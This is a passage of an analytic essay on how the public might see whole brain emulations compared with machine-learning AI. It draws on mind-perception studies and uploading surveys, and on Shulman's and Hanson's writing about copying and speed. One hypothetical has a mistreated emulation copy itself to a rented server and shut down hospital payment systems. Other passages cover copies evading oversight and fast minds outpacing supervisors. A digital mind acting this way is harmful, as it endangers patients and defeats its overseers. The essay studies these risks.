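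Several things could explain why this android fared better than Emma. Agreeing that something is conscious is easier than placing it on a scale beside a chimpanzee. The participants were also young (25 on average), came from more than 100 countries, and had answered an advertisement for a free personality test, so their views are a poor guide to those of American voters. Perhaps most importantly, the android was a duplicate of the participant. People may be more willing to believe software has a mind when they imagine the mind is their own, and this would make little difference to how they see an emulation of a stranger.

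### Gradual replacement, a scan after death, and a living original

Whether people class an emulation as a human or as an AI could depend as much on how it was made as on how well it works. Suppose three emulations of the same woman run identical software. Surgeons made the first by replacing her neurons one at a time while she was alive. Technicians made the second by scanning her brain after she died, and started it some years later. The third is a copy of her, and she is still alive.

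The gradual case has the strongest support, having produced the largest increase in Ladak and Caviola's experiments, where Emma kept her memories and other psychological traits. But the story also made Emma a childhood friend who had chosen the operation, confirmed at every step that she felt the same, and still had her biological body. The friendship or the body might explain her higher rating better than the slow pace of the surgery. Participants also mildly approved of the gradual upload in Laakasuo and colleagues' story, though they weren't asked whether the scientist was still human.

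None of these experiments describes a scan made after death, although present scanning methods point towards that case. The closest is the version of Emma with an exact digital copy of a brain, which scored slightly below the ant. A real emulation of this kind would have a name, a family and a past, all of which might raise its standing. But the person scanned would have been declared dead, and nobody could have asked them halfway through the process whether they still felt like themselves. Sceptics could easily say that the person died and that engineers later built something resembling them.

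Sytsma and Snater's android is the closest match to an emulation whose original is still alive, since participants had to imagine a duplicate existing alongside them. They were about as willing to call the android conscious as they were a physical copy, but less willing to call the android alive or give it human rights. The public would also have an obvious candidate for the real person in the living original, whether or not people felt uneasy about seeing two of the same individual.

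These results suggest that people would be most likely to see an emulation as human if it came from gradual replacement, but they don't show how the other two stories compare. The studies used different scales and samples, and a fair test would give all three stories to comparable groups with the same questions. Even this partial ranking is awkward for safety writers, who want researchers that an operator can run at several times human speed and in many copies. A friend with chips in her skull offers neither until someone copies the contents of the chips to a data centre, and she then becomes one of the cases that people are less likely to see as human.

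### Whether seeing a mind makes people feel safer

In the AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that people who saw more mind in language models also felt less threatened by AI. Advocates of emulation might hope this means people will fear a machine less once they recognise a mind in it. But the finding is only a correlation, and people who enjoy talking to chatbots may come to see them as both thoughtful and harmless without either belief causing the other.

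Experiments, which can separate cause from effect, give the hope little support. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an imaginary AI assistant called Corion to 2,702 people across four experiments. One experiment varied whether Corion could set its own goals and turn itself on, and another varied whether it had sensations and moods. When a cool breeze came into the room, for instance, the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content long afterwards.

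Participants then rated how harmful robots and AIs in general might be. Making Corion autonomous raised their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and so did making it sentient. Only the sentient version increased support for bans on advanced AI. The results were less clear in the last two experiments, which varied both qualities together. Across all four experiments, autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience was inconsistent, so they don't show that giving a machine feelings reassures people.

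Sentience and autonomy would be hard to separate in an emulated person, who would have feelings and goals by definition. Participants who learned only that Corion was sentient also rated it about 37 points higher out of 100 for autonomy, although they had read nothing about its independence. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found an AI with both thought and emotion scarier than one with either alone.

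Research on eeriness helps explain why feelings in a machine might disturb people. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed participants either a robot's human-like face or only its mechanical parts. People found the robot more unnerving when they saw its face, and the difference depended on how much they thought it could feel, not on how well they thought it could plan. In another experiment, people found a computer more unnerving when it was described as feeling hunger and fear than when it was described as able only to plan and act. Gray and Wegner argue that people regard feeling as essential to humans and absent from machines, so a machine that seems to feel violates a basic expectation.

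If that is right, the effect of an emulation's feelings depends on how people have already classed it. Its grief, for example, would seem normal to people who thought of it as human but disturbing to people who thought of it as a machine. An experiment by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler supports this. Participants found empathic virtual characters eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs than when they believed humans were controlling them, even though they rated the characters as equally human-like and attractive. An emulation might not seem eerie if people accepted it as a person, but unlike an avatar controlled by a human, it has no living person behind it. *Robots As Intentional Agents*, a 2017 review, adds that perceiving a mind in an agent can make people view it more negatively when they can't tell whether to class it as human or robot, which is roughly the position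 an emulation would be in.

Later studies have reproduced the unease with chatbots and smart speakers, though researchers dispute its size. Jang and colleagues report a meta-regression, a statistical comparison across many studies, in which appearance often had a stronger effect on eeriness than described feelings did. The effect of the descriptions became negligible when participants could also see the machine. In their own experiment, 193 university students had a scripted session with an AI counsellor. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little about its own experiences, and less close if it confided deep emotions. When it looked human, deeper disclosures generally improved their opinion of it. People might therefore respond better to an emulation that appeared on screen with its original face than to the same emulation communicating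 only by text. They can also find something eerie, such as a talking doll, without seeing it as a threat.

Feelings and competence also seem to earn different kinds of goodwill. In the experiments in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people who played games for money with bots were more generous to bots that seemed able to feel, and more trusting of bots that seemed able to think and plan. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found something similar among 410 Americans who answered quiz questions and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with more emotion took it slightly less often. Yet people who thought it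 more conscious said they trusted it more in general.

Salamon's case for emulations relies on their caring about us, which depends more on feeling than on intelligence. In these studies, seeing a machine as able to feel made people kinder to it more reliably than it made them willing to depend on it. But the stakes were very low. An adviser on a quiz question, such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany, can be wrong but has no opportunity to betray anyone, so a quiz can't show whether people would trust a caring supervisor more than one that is only clever.

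## Danger to the emulated person and danger from the emulated person

Someone who calls emulation unsafe may mean that the emulated person is in danger or that the emulated person is a danger to others. An emulation could be tortured, deleted, stolen or owned by a company. It could also seize power or escape the control of whoever runs it. Salamon and the other writers who compare emulations with machine-learning AI worry mainly about danger from emulations, but research on public attitudes to uploading has mostly recorded worries about danger to them.

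A measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. Suppose operators can pause an emulated engineer at any moment and restart her from last week's saved state. They can stop her before she does much damage, but they can also erase a week of her life whenever she complains. A law against restarting her without her consent would protect her but weaken their control. Two people who tell a pollster that emulation is dangerous could therefore want opposite laws. Good computer security is unusual in reducing both dangers, because a thief who copied the engineer's file could torment her or force her to attack a bank.

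### Thornton's surveys

Angela Thornton's doctoral research at the University of Nottingham appears to be the most detailed on what worries people about uploading. Thornton serves on the board of Carboncopies, the doctorate's industry partner, according to NCRM's webinar announcement, *A Contemporary Understanding of Whole Brain Emulation and Mind Uploading* (2023).

*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports results from two surveys. Thornton ran the first online in spring 2020 with 82 people, mainly in the UK. The second, of 128 people, ran in stages between February 2023 and February 2024, with most participants recruited through Prolific. Between the surveys, Thornton interviewed the same people repeatedly, a method described in an article for The Conversation. *Future World of Mind Uploading* (Thornton, 2023) reports that, by March 2023, a group of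 12 had been taking part since 2020.

Participants in the second survey spent an average of 71 minutes on a website called Afterlives. Thornton hoped that stories would engage people, having found that they reacted strongly for or against uploading and were reluctant to consider other views. After an introduction by a neuroscientist, participants watched edited video clips about two uploaded men and answered questions at relevant points in the stories. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, dies at 27 after a car accident and enters a virtual world run by a company. Simon, from the video game *SOMA*, has his brain scanned after a crash in 2015 and begins life as an upload in 2104, after a meteor has destroyed almost everything on Earth. Only 4 per cent of participants had definitely played *SOMA* before, and 10 per cent had definitely watched *Upload*.

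In 2020, just over a quarter of participants said they would upload if their body were dying, and almost twice as many said they would not. Among the website participants, 38 per cent were willing. These two figures are weak evidence that favourability towards uploading rose, although Thornton and colleagues see the difference as part of a significant rise. The website group had just spent over an hour with stories about uploaded characters, and no control group answered the questions without the stories. The samples are also small, so even if both had been random, a gap of about 12 points would have a margin of error of about 13. They weren't random, and Prolific users aren't typical of the public.

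Most website participants wanted to survive only as the original, although 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. They had recently watched a clip in which Simon feels he is just a copy, left behind while the "original" Simon goes into space, and this may have lowered the figure. The question was whether a copy would count as survival, so the answers can't show whether people would fear someone else's copies.

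Most participants said they would be troubled by no longer being strictly human, but most also thought an uploaded life would be worth living. They gave mostly negative answers when completing the sentence "If I was an upload, I would feel ...". One person expected to feel "disconnected much like Simon", so at least some answers came fairly directly from the clips.

### What people worried about most

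Participants also chose their top three from a list of worries about uploading and ranked them. A first place earned three points, a second place two and a third place one. The article's text mentions thirteen worries, but its table lists fourteen, which received 717 points in total. Thornton and colleagues did not group the worries by who is in danger, but most are easy to sort that way.

| Kind of worry | Items and points | Total | Share |
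|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the emulated person | Mental abuse or torture (95), hacking or lack of privacy (66), ownership of my mind (64), hardware failure (40) | 265 | 37% |
| Danger from the emulated person | Corrupt or evil minds preserved (38) | 38 | 5% |
| Could involve either | Unequal access (49), impact on humanity as a species (32) | 81 | 11% |
| Meaning, identity, religion and the body | Life would lose its meaning (71), just a copy or clone (66), against religion or spiritual beliefs (64), against natural laws (57), no physical body (36), life should be finite (30), need for sensory input and output (9) | 333 | 46% |

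Danger to the emulated person received seven times as many points as danger from that person, but much of the difference arises because the list had four items of the first kind and only one of the second. If participants had chosen at random from the fourteen items, the four would have received about 29 per cent of the points and the one about 7 per cent. The actual shares were not very far from that, at 37 and 5 per cent. The four items about danger to the emulated person averaged 66 points each, less than twice the score of "corrupt/evil minds preserved", the one item about danger from that person.

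Points are also a poor guide to how many people shared a worry. The 38 points for corrupt minds could have come from as few as 13 people (10 per cent of the sample), nearly all ranking it first, or as many as 38 (30 per cent), all ranking it third. By the same arithmetic, between 32 and 95 people chose mental abuse. It is unlikely, but possible, that more people chose corrupt minds than abuse. The individual answers, held in the University of Nottingham's data repository, could show how many people chose each.

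The ranking does show that mental abuse was the leading worry among the options offered. This fits the comments from the 2020 survey, in which people mentioned abuse, exploitation and loss of privacy without having seen the clips. But the earlier survey may also have encouraged such answers. Thornton's dataset *Mind uploading* (2021) is subtitled "freedom or slavery?", and anyone who saw that title would have thought first about what might happen to the person uploaded.

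Another danger to the emulated person, being unable to die, came up when participants chose between living forever and a fixed extension of life of a length they could decide. The extension was more popular, at 41 per cent. Some who chose it feared endless loneliness or boredom, and one compared immortality to a life sentence. The list of worries included hardware failure, which could end an emulation's life against its will, but not somebody keeping it running against its will.

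### Why the ranking does not show that people think emulations harmless

The list did not include losing control of emulations, emulations multiplying, or emulations outpacing biological humans, so participants could not rank the dangers that matter most in the comparison with AI. "Corrupt/evil minds preserved" is a narrower worry that covers a dictator who has himself scanned, but not a well-meaning person whose thousand copies end up running a country.

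Thornton and colleagues recognise that the list may be incomplete, but report that comments at the end of the website revealed no "substantive missing areas". That is slight evidence that fear of emulations was not on participants' minds. But by then they had spent more than an hour considering what it would be like to be an upload. The clips focused on themes such as immortality, subjective experience and having a body, and participants answered questions about how they would feel, whether they would be troubled and what would make their new life worth living. Even the list of worries included "ownership of my mind".

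People who imagine themselves as the upload have little reason to see it as a threat, because they know their own intentions and probably think them harmless. They may also want freedoms for themselves that they would not want an uploaded stranger to have. Just over half of the website participants wanted a physical body, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. A body would let an emulation touch things and move around, but it would also let it leave the building and go among other people. Thornton did not ask participants to imagine living near such an emulation.

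*Should death do us part?* analyzes 1,012 YouTube comments on the 2021 documentary *Artificial Immortality*. These comments come closer to showing what people say about uploading when nobody has asked them to imagine it happening to themselves. The largest theme, with 417 comments, was doubt that a digital version would be the same person. One commenter wrote, "I die, but a digital copy lives on. It isn't me." Another 233 comments were religious or spiritual, and 84 were about losing someone. The article leaves out a further theme, social and ethical concerns about AI futures, where fear of digital minds would most likely appear. The documentary also deals largely with avatars built from people's data, so many commenters were probably not thinking of a scanned brain.

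People do seem to worry about emulations' effects on others when the subject is greater ability. The abstract of the doctoral thesis *Our futures in mind uploading* (Thornton, 2024) reports that participants were particularly concerned about neurotechnology that would augment human capabilities. They wanted regulation to prevent discrimination and to stop the gap between the privileged and everyone else from widening. Thornton and colleagues also cite a 2016 Pew Research Center study in which about two-thirds of Americans were worried about brain implants for healthy people, and people were especially wary of creating "superhumans". An emulation running five times as fast as a human brain could well seem superhuman to them, even if it had only an ordinary person's intelligence.

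Thornton raised a related possibility in an interview with the magazine *Dazed*, published as *How companies like Neuralink could upload human brains into cyberspace* (Waite, 2023). The worst cases Thornton described included somebody hijacking a person's neural data to torture them, but also the rich and powerful getting the technology first, followed by discrimination against people who had not uploaded. A living accountant who can't find work because employers prefer uploaded ones has lost out to emulations, even if every emulation is honest and obeys its operators. "Unequal access" is therefore hard to place in the ranking, since some participants may have been sorry for people who couldn't afford to upload, while others may have feared what those who could would do with their advantage. The article's most vivid image of danger from emulations, a virtual world populated by millions of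 Elon Musks, comes from Waite, not from Thornton or the survey participants.

### When a mistreated emulation rebels

Danger to an emulated person can also lead to danger from her. Suppose a company owns an emulated programmer and makes her work sixteen subjective hours a day. Whenever she refuses, her managers restart her from a saved state in which she is still willing. Then she finds messages that earlier versions of her hid in the code, and realises what the company has done. She copies herself to a rented server and shuts down the company's payment system, along with those of several hospitals that use the same software.

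The two dangers are still distinct here because they harm different people, first the programmer and then the company and the hospitals' patients. Either could happen without the other, since the company could abuse her for years without her finding out, and a well-treated emulation could seize power out of ambition. But in this story the abuse gives her the motive to rebel, so estimating how dangerous she is requires knowing how the company treats her.

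This also complicates Thornton's ranking. A participant might have put mental abuse first out of sympathy for the victim, or because abused people sometimes take revenge. Either way, the answer would earn three points and count as danger to the emulated person in the table. A survey could separate these reasons by telling one group that an emulation is well treated and another that the same emulation is mistreated, then asking both how likely it is to harm other people. If only the mistreated version alarmed people, they would be judging the operators as much as the emulation.

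It isn't obvious whether this would make emulations seem safer or more dangerous than machine-learning AI. An emulation's anger would at least be familiar, and people might think that its owners could prevent a rebellion by treating it decently. But they might also expect a human mind to resent captivity more than a trained program would. Fear of a revolt is not specific to emulations, and stories about mistreated uploads draw on older stories about machines. Kanta Dihal discusses artificial intelligence alongside slavery and revolt in a conference abstract published by TORCH, Oxford University's humanities research centre. Dihal points out that people who achieved a life of ease did so by handing the work to an exploited underclass, and that giving machines minds raises ethical problems that giving them muscle power does not.

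The possibility of a justified rebellion complicates Salamon's idea of gaining safety by resetting and confining emulated people. In the programmer's story, the restarts kept her obedient for a while by erasing her memory of each refusal, but they were also her main grievance once she discovered them. Even if the erasure were perfect, her family, other emulations or a sympathetic engineer with the right password might still act on her behalf.

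Choosing a kinder person to emulate would not remove this problem, because the human values that Salamon relies on include opposition to slavery. A programmer who cared about others might well refuse to harm the hospitals, but she would also have good reason to help the company's other emulations escape.

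## What copying one person many times changes

Suppose a hospital scans the brain of a dying teacher. It might keep the scan as a backup and never run it. After her death, her family might start a single emulation, which would take over her friendships and perhaps her job. Or the education ministry might run a thousand copies of her at once, one for each school.

A backup can't act, so it endangers other people only if somebody runs it. A single replacement raises hard questions about whether the original person has survived and who owns their property, but there is still only one of them. Running many copies at once is different because one person could become as numerous as a workforce, an electorate or an army. The same file can be used in all three ways, depending only on what its holder chooses and how many computers are available. Polls about replacing a dead parent, or about surviving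 as a copy oneself, are therefore weak evidence of whether people would accept a thousand copies of a stranger.

### The safety of having one body

People trust each other with power partly for reasons unrelated to character. A general has to sleep and can be in only one place at a time. To stage a coup, he needs hundreds of officers, any of whom might refuse or warn the president. Juries, elections and second signatures on large payments all rely on different people noticing and wanting different things.

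A general with ten thousand copies of himself would need far fewer accomplices. The objection is that much of the safety we associate with human beings comes from there being many different ones. It applies even if emulations are human minds and work properly, and even if the general isn't unusually wicked.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why copies might act together even more closely than this. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such groups would have a large economic advantage. An operator could save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task ends. No copy would work tired, so output might rise severalfold. Most people would resist being deleted every hour,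 but someone who regarded the other copies as herself might not. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the willing groups drive everyone else out of the market.

The same method would keep copies loyal. Operators could test a saved state in staged situations until they knew its loyalties, run copies from it for a short time, and replace them before their values changed. They could then fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies that held the same views, perhaps with one copy assigned to watch each of the other residents. Shulman points out that a government could use this to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

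Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary citizens would be horrified by that loss, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies as it built new hardware, and might regard losing them as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day.

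In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects a less unified outcome. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and predicts that the thousand most productive clans would earn most of the wages. He expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust families or identical twins, and each clan to borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain with employers as a unit. Clans would also favour their own members, causing more trouble than family nepotism does now, and form shifting coalitions that dominate city politics. Hanson's forecast mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

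### One official, a thousand times

Copying can also cause trouble without any loyalty between copies. Suppose Ruth approves public contracts and has refused bribes for thirty years. Her government starts 1,000 copies of her from one saved state and puts each in charge of a district. A fraudster then sends every district the same forged engineering report, which an official of Ruth's ability has a 1 per cent chance of believing. If the copies all react alike, they compare with 1,000 different officials as follows:

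| | 1,000 different officials | 1,000 copies of Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Average number deceived | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody is deceived | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that everybody is deceived | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Chance that a forgery gets past two signatories | 0.01% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same, but a few of the different officials will almost certainly fail, leaving many others who could raise the alarm, while the copies usually all succeed and occasionally all fail. Requiring a second signature makes fraud a hundred times harder with different officials but no harder with copies. Real copies would fall somewhere between the two columns because their recent experiences would differ.

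A thief who stole Ruth's file would make this much worse. He could run her in private, try a lie on her, reset her and try another until one worked, then use it on the copies in all 1,000 districts. Salamon wanted operators to test emulations repeatedly from a saved state, and a thief could use the same technique for fraud. A criminal who kidnapped one human official would learn very little about how to deceive the other 999. The stolen Ruth would also know any passwords she knew when the government saved her file.

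Copies would be hard to fit into elections. If every copy has a vote, Ruth has a thousand, and a rich candidate can pay to have supporters copied. If the copies share one vote, then copies who have lived apart for years and now disagree have to agree on how to cast it. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly. He considers weighting votes by speed instead, which would require intrusive monitoring. The cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so weighting votes by speed would come close to allocating them by spending on hardware.

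For now, the expense is a strong safeguard. At the running costs estimated in 2026, the 1,000 copies would cost $20 million to $80 million an hour. They would also need 10 million to 40 million H100-equivalent chips, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates the world's stock at about 40 million at the end of 2026. Nobody could secretly run that many copies on that hardware. Ruth's file would also be awkward to steal, because at 3.5 petabytes it would take about a month to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. These protections would weaken as computers became cheaper, so a safety case that relied on them would eventually fail.

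### Whether copies would drift apart, check each other or need a licence

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson argues that copies would not stay alike if they did different work. A copy who spent ten years on bridge contracts would learn different things from one in hospital procurement, and nobody may know how to merge the two minds afterwards. An employer who insisted on fresh copies of Ruth would give up most of that specialised skill. Hanson also notes that organisms and small teams share values closely but nations don't, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. And copies could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights and contracts, without any special devotion to one another.

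I find this convincing as an argument against a single superorganism running the world, but less so against the danger in Ruth's case, because her copies share blind spots whether or not they are devoted to each other. Drift would gradually reduce that problem, but the government chose Ruth because it knew what she was like, and drift would also make the copies less like her. Resetting them every week would preserve her honesty, but also her blind spots.

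Copies could catch some of each other's mistakes, such as those caused by haste or a missing document. They would be worse at catching errors that come from something Ruth has believed since university, and they might be reluctant to report one another. Shulman's more promising suggestion is to mix copies of different people. Two countries that distrust each other could staff a treaty inspection team with copies from both sides. Every member would see the same sensor data and could independently raise the alarm through channels that allowed only short public messages. The team would regularly return to its saved state, so that neither country's inspectors could take the other's secrets home.

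Hanson describes a related use of short-lived copies. Two people who disagree each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy shows the other the secret evidence, and the computer outputs only a yes or no. A suspicious legislator could use this to check a secret military programme without learning its details, which no living inspector can do. Copying can therefore support oversight as well as undermine it, at least if the copies don't mind being erased after the inspection.

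A licensing system could limit how many copies of each person may run. The limit would be fairly easy to enforce while each emulation needed at least 10,000 chips, because a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Hanson thinks that if hardware were cheap, effective limits would need strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman adds that a country with strict limits might fall behind one without them, and would then have to abandon its rules or accept the other's dominance.

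Governments could instead require variety by emulating a thousand officials once each, but the scans would be expensive. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one human brain would cost very roughly a billion dollars. Later scans would be cheaper because laboratories could reuse the microscopes. Copying an existing file would still cost almost nothing by comparison, so an operator under pressure to save money would make more copies of Ruth.

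### Identical faces and identical uniforms

Researchers have tested how people react to pictures of humans who look exactly alike, but not how they react to copies of an emulation. Yonemitsu, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *The clone devaluation effect*, edited photographs so that several people had the same face. In the first of six online studies, 112 Japanese participants rated pictures of six men with one face, six men with different faces, and one man alone. Participants found the identical men more unpleasant and less realistic than the different men, and eerier by 0.59 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. In a later study with 175 people, two identical faces were enough to produce the effect, which grew stronger up to four faces and then levelled off.

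The unease seems to come from seeing one identity in several bodies. When the researchers duplicated the faces of celebrity twins, the 99 participants who recognised everyone in the pictures found the twins much less eerie than ordinary celebrities with duplicated faces. In another study, with 881 people, telling some participants that the identical strangers were twins, triplets and so on made the pictures a little less eerie, though still eerier than pictures of people with different faces. A follow-up, *Does duplication of local facial features matter?*, also supports this explanation, because scrambled versions of duplicated faces were hardly any eerier than scrambled versions of different ones.

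People can find a reassuring explanation for identical twins, but not for copies of an emulation, which really did begin as one person. An operator could avoid the eeriness of identical faces by giving each copy a different face on screen. But people might then meet a committee of twelve without realising that all twelve members were copies of Ruth, so the disguise would make the copies more dangerous as well as less eerie. Yonemitsu and colleagues measured eeriness, pleasantness and realism, but did not ask whether anyone thought the identical men would do harm.

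Looking alike can also make individuals seem to have less of a mind. Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in the crowd*, showed 84 commuters in Boston a drawing of a sea creature, alone or with up to four identical companions. The more companions it had, the less the commuters credited it with beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence. The researchers also showed 66 students a photograph of three university employees and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how well various traits described the men. Ratings for traits linked to thought and feeling, such as being curious or ambitious, averaged 41 when the men wore identical uniforms and 48 when they wore their own clothes.

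Students who saw the men in their own clothes but read that they normally wore uniforms gave an average of 47. Seeing the sameness therefore seemed to matter more than knowing about it, although with 66 students split into three groups, the difference between 41 and 47 fell just short of statistical significance. If the result holds for emulations, seeing a row of identical faces would lower mind perception more than reading that a thousand copies exist. But people can see less mind in someone without fearing them, and the students thought the uniformed men more polite and thorough than rude and disorganised. Copying is more likely to reduce moral concern, because people may care less about deleting one of a thousand copies than about deleting the only one.

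People who see less of a mind in each copy may also see more of one in the group. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* reports that the more people credit a group with a mind, the less they credit its members with minds. People who saw Ruth's copies this way might regard them as one official with a thousand desks, which is close to Shulman's picture.

One experiment did measure perceived threat, but with robots. *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017) compared reactions to single robots, varied groups and cohesive groups in the United States and Japan. People in both countries found the cohesive groups more threatening than the varied ones. Compared with single robots, they thought the varied groups had more of a mind and were more willing to interact with them. This is the most direct evidence that sameness can look dangerous, though nobody knows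 whether it would apply to copies of a human.

People can also find something eerie without thinking it more dangerous. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants who came to believe that perfectly humanlike robots could have conscious minds saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness than other participants did (an average of 5.06 against 4.08), but they rated the threat to human safety almost the same (4.21 against 4.33). Someone could therefore find a thousand copies of Ruth an affront to human individuality without expecting them to hurt anybody.

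### AI clones of living people

Companies already sell chatbots and video avatars trained on a particular person's messages, speeches and meetings. Researchers can use these AI clones to ask people about duplicates they can easily imagine, although the clones are not emulations.

In a 2023 study from the University of British Columbia, Patrick Lee, Dongwook Yoon and two colleagues presented 20 people with eight imagined scenarios about AI clones. Their article in The Conversation, *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, describes three kinds of worry. Participants feared that a clone might exploit or displace them, that having one would damage their sense of being a unique individual, and that people might become too attached to a clone of someone they knew or get a false picture of that person. All of these would harm the person copied or people close to them. The article doesn't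 mention any participant worrying that a large number of clones could outvote or overpower people.

A clone may also change the person it imitates. *Social Media Clones* (2025) found that users tend to behave more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. The usual argument about drift overlooks this effect because it assumes that copies move away from the original.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on how people respond to copies of someone in authority. It reports on six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI clones that stood in for managers at work. Participants expected to trust a clone more if they already trusted the manager, and one manager thought people would be more open with it than with a generic AI agent because it would feel like talking to someone they knew. This supports the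 hope that trust in a person could carry over to a copy. But that trust weakened when workers couldn't tell whether the manager or the clone had written a message, or when they felt that the manager couldn't be bothered to see them.

Participants often liked the idea that a clone could help many workers at once, because good managers are scarce. They feared how power would be used. Managers worried about being blamed for what a clone had said, and workers worried about being blamed for following its advice. One manager thought staff would feel they had two bosses, one of them coldly rational and always asking questions. In one worker's story, which resembles Ruth's problem, an employee exploits the predictable rules of an AI-run company, embezzles money and moves on before anyone notices.

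An emulation would address some of these complaints. One manager objected that nobody can put a lifetime of experience into a knowledge base, but a faithful emulation would have that experience. It would not resolve the concerns about blame or surveillance, and would probably make both worse, because a copy that thinks like the manager could take over far more of the job. The workshops had 23 participants, aged 24 to 45, so they can show what worries exist but not how common they are.

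### Whether copies of an AI would cause the same fear

Machine-learning AI is at least as easy to copy as an emulation. Everyone who uses a given chatbot model is already talking to a copy of the same trained system, and a trick that works on one copy will often work on the others. Shulman's 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the argument about superorganisms to intelligent programs in general. So copying doesn't show that emulations are more dangerous than AI, but it does remove one reason for thinking them safer, because a person who can run in a thousand places no longer has the limits that make one person manageable.

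The public might still react differently to copied emulations and copied AIs. People expect machines of the same model to be identical, and Yonemitsu and colleagues suspect that plainly robotic faces would not produce the clone devaluation effect. If they are right, copies of an AI would seem less eerie than copies of a woman, but they might not seem less dangerous, given how people responded to Fraune and colleagues' cohesive robots.

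Ruth's thousand copies could also ask for votes, pensions and seats on juries. Few people would take such requests seriously from a chatbot, but the more firmly the public believed that each copy was human, the harder the requests would be to refuse. Advocates hope this belief will make emulations seem safe, but it could make a large number of them more alarming.

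## What running faster than biological humans changes

An emulation doesn't need copies to gain an advantage over everyone else. It could also do so by thinking faster. The arithmetic is simple:

subjective time = speedup × clock time

Early emulations might run at about five times human speed, according to an estimate in the 2026 memo, which would give them five weeks of thought in one week. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that emulations in the economy he foresees typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, which would give them about 2.7 years of thought in one day.

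### A lawyer with 38 years to prepare

Suppose a company emulates its best lawyer, Daniel, and runs one copy of him. A regulator then asks a court to block the company's merger. Every delay that seems short to the other people involved gives Daniel time to think:

| Clock time | Daniel's time at 5× | Daniel's time at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-second pause in conversation | 50 seconds | Nearly 3 hours |
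| A supervisor's 16 hours away from the office | Just over 3 days | 22 months |
| Two weeks for the court to hear the case | 10 weeks | 38 years |
| Six months for a legislature to pass a bill | 2.5 years | 500 years |

At a speedup of 5, the regulator could roughly match Daniel by putting five good lawyers on the case. That would not work at a speedup of 1,000, and the court couldn't help by granting more time, because each extra day for the regulator would give Daniel another 2.7 years. If the legislature closed a tax loophole at noon, by four o'clock he would have had more than five months to look for another.

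His supervisor would have a similar problem. Suppose it takes one hour to check 100 hours of Daniel's work. If Daniel runs at 5 times human speed, checking takes three minutes of every clock hour. At 1,000 times, it takes ten people working constantly, and each of them sees only a tenth of his work.

Daniel is no cleverer than he was before the scan, and he has the same loyalties and blind spots. He could be fully human and decent and still have more power than any lawyer has ever had. A thousand copies of him would also produce 1,000 days of thought in a day, but they would have to divide the work and explain it to one another. They would be little help with a plan in which each step depends on the last, whereas a single fast mind can work through the steps in order and remember them all.

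Speed helps much less when the work involves waiting for people or physical processes. A fast emulation can't make a witness answer sooner or concrete set faster, and Hanson argues that faster minds alone would not do much to speed up economic growth. The advantage is greatest in work that is mostly thinking, such as law, programming and military planning.

Speed would also shorten the time operators have to notice the drift in character that faulty learning rules could cause. A subjective month takes six days at a speedup of 5 and 44 minutes at 1,000, so a fast emulation could change a great deal in less than an hour. But operators could also use speed to test for drift. At a speedup of 1,000, they could run a spare copy through a subjective year in under nine hours and check how it had changed before giving the original any responsibility.

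### Fast bosses and slow humans

Hanson expects emulations to run at many speeds, depending on their jobs and what they can afford. The cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Managers and programmers would run fast, while retired emulations would run slowly. Speeds would cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below, and these levels would work somewhat like social classes, with faster emulations having higher status. Biological humans, who can't speed up, would live comfortably on the margins of the emulations' society.

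Some of these changes affect safety. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, partly because leaders could run faster than the people they govern. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, he suggests that a large organisation would be tempted to fill its top thousand or more management jobs with one very fast emulation. Even without copying anybody, that organisation would have no other managers to object to a bad order. People might also need to renew their trust in a fast emulation often. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, and at a speedup of 1,000, three subjective centuries pass in less than four months.

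Hardware costs might lead operators to run one emulation faster instead of running more copies. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a faster emulation needs more computing power but about the same amount of memory. Memory determines the number of chips in the 2026 memo's design, so an operator who wanted five subjective hours of work per clock hour could pay about $40,000 for one emulation at a speedup of 5, or $200,000 for five copies at human speed.

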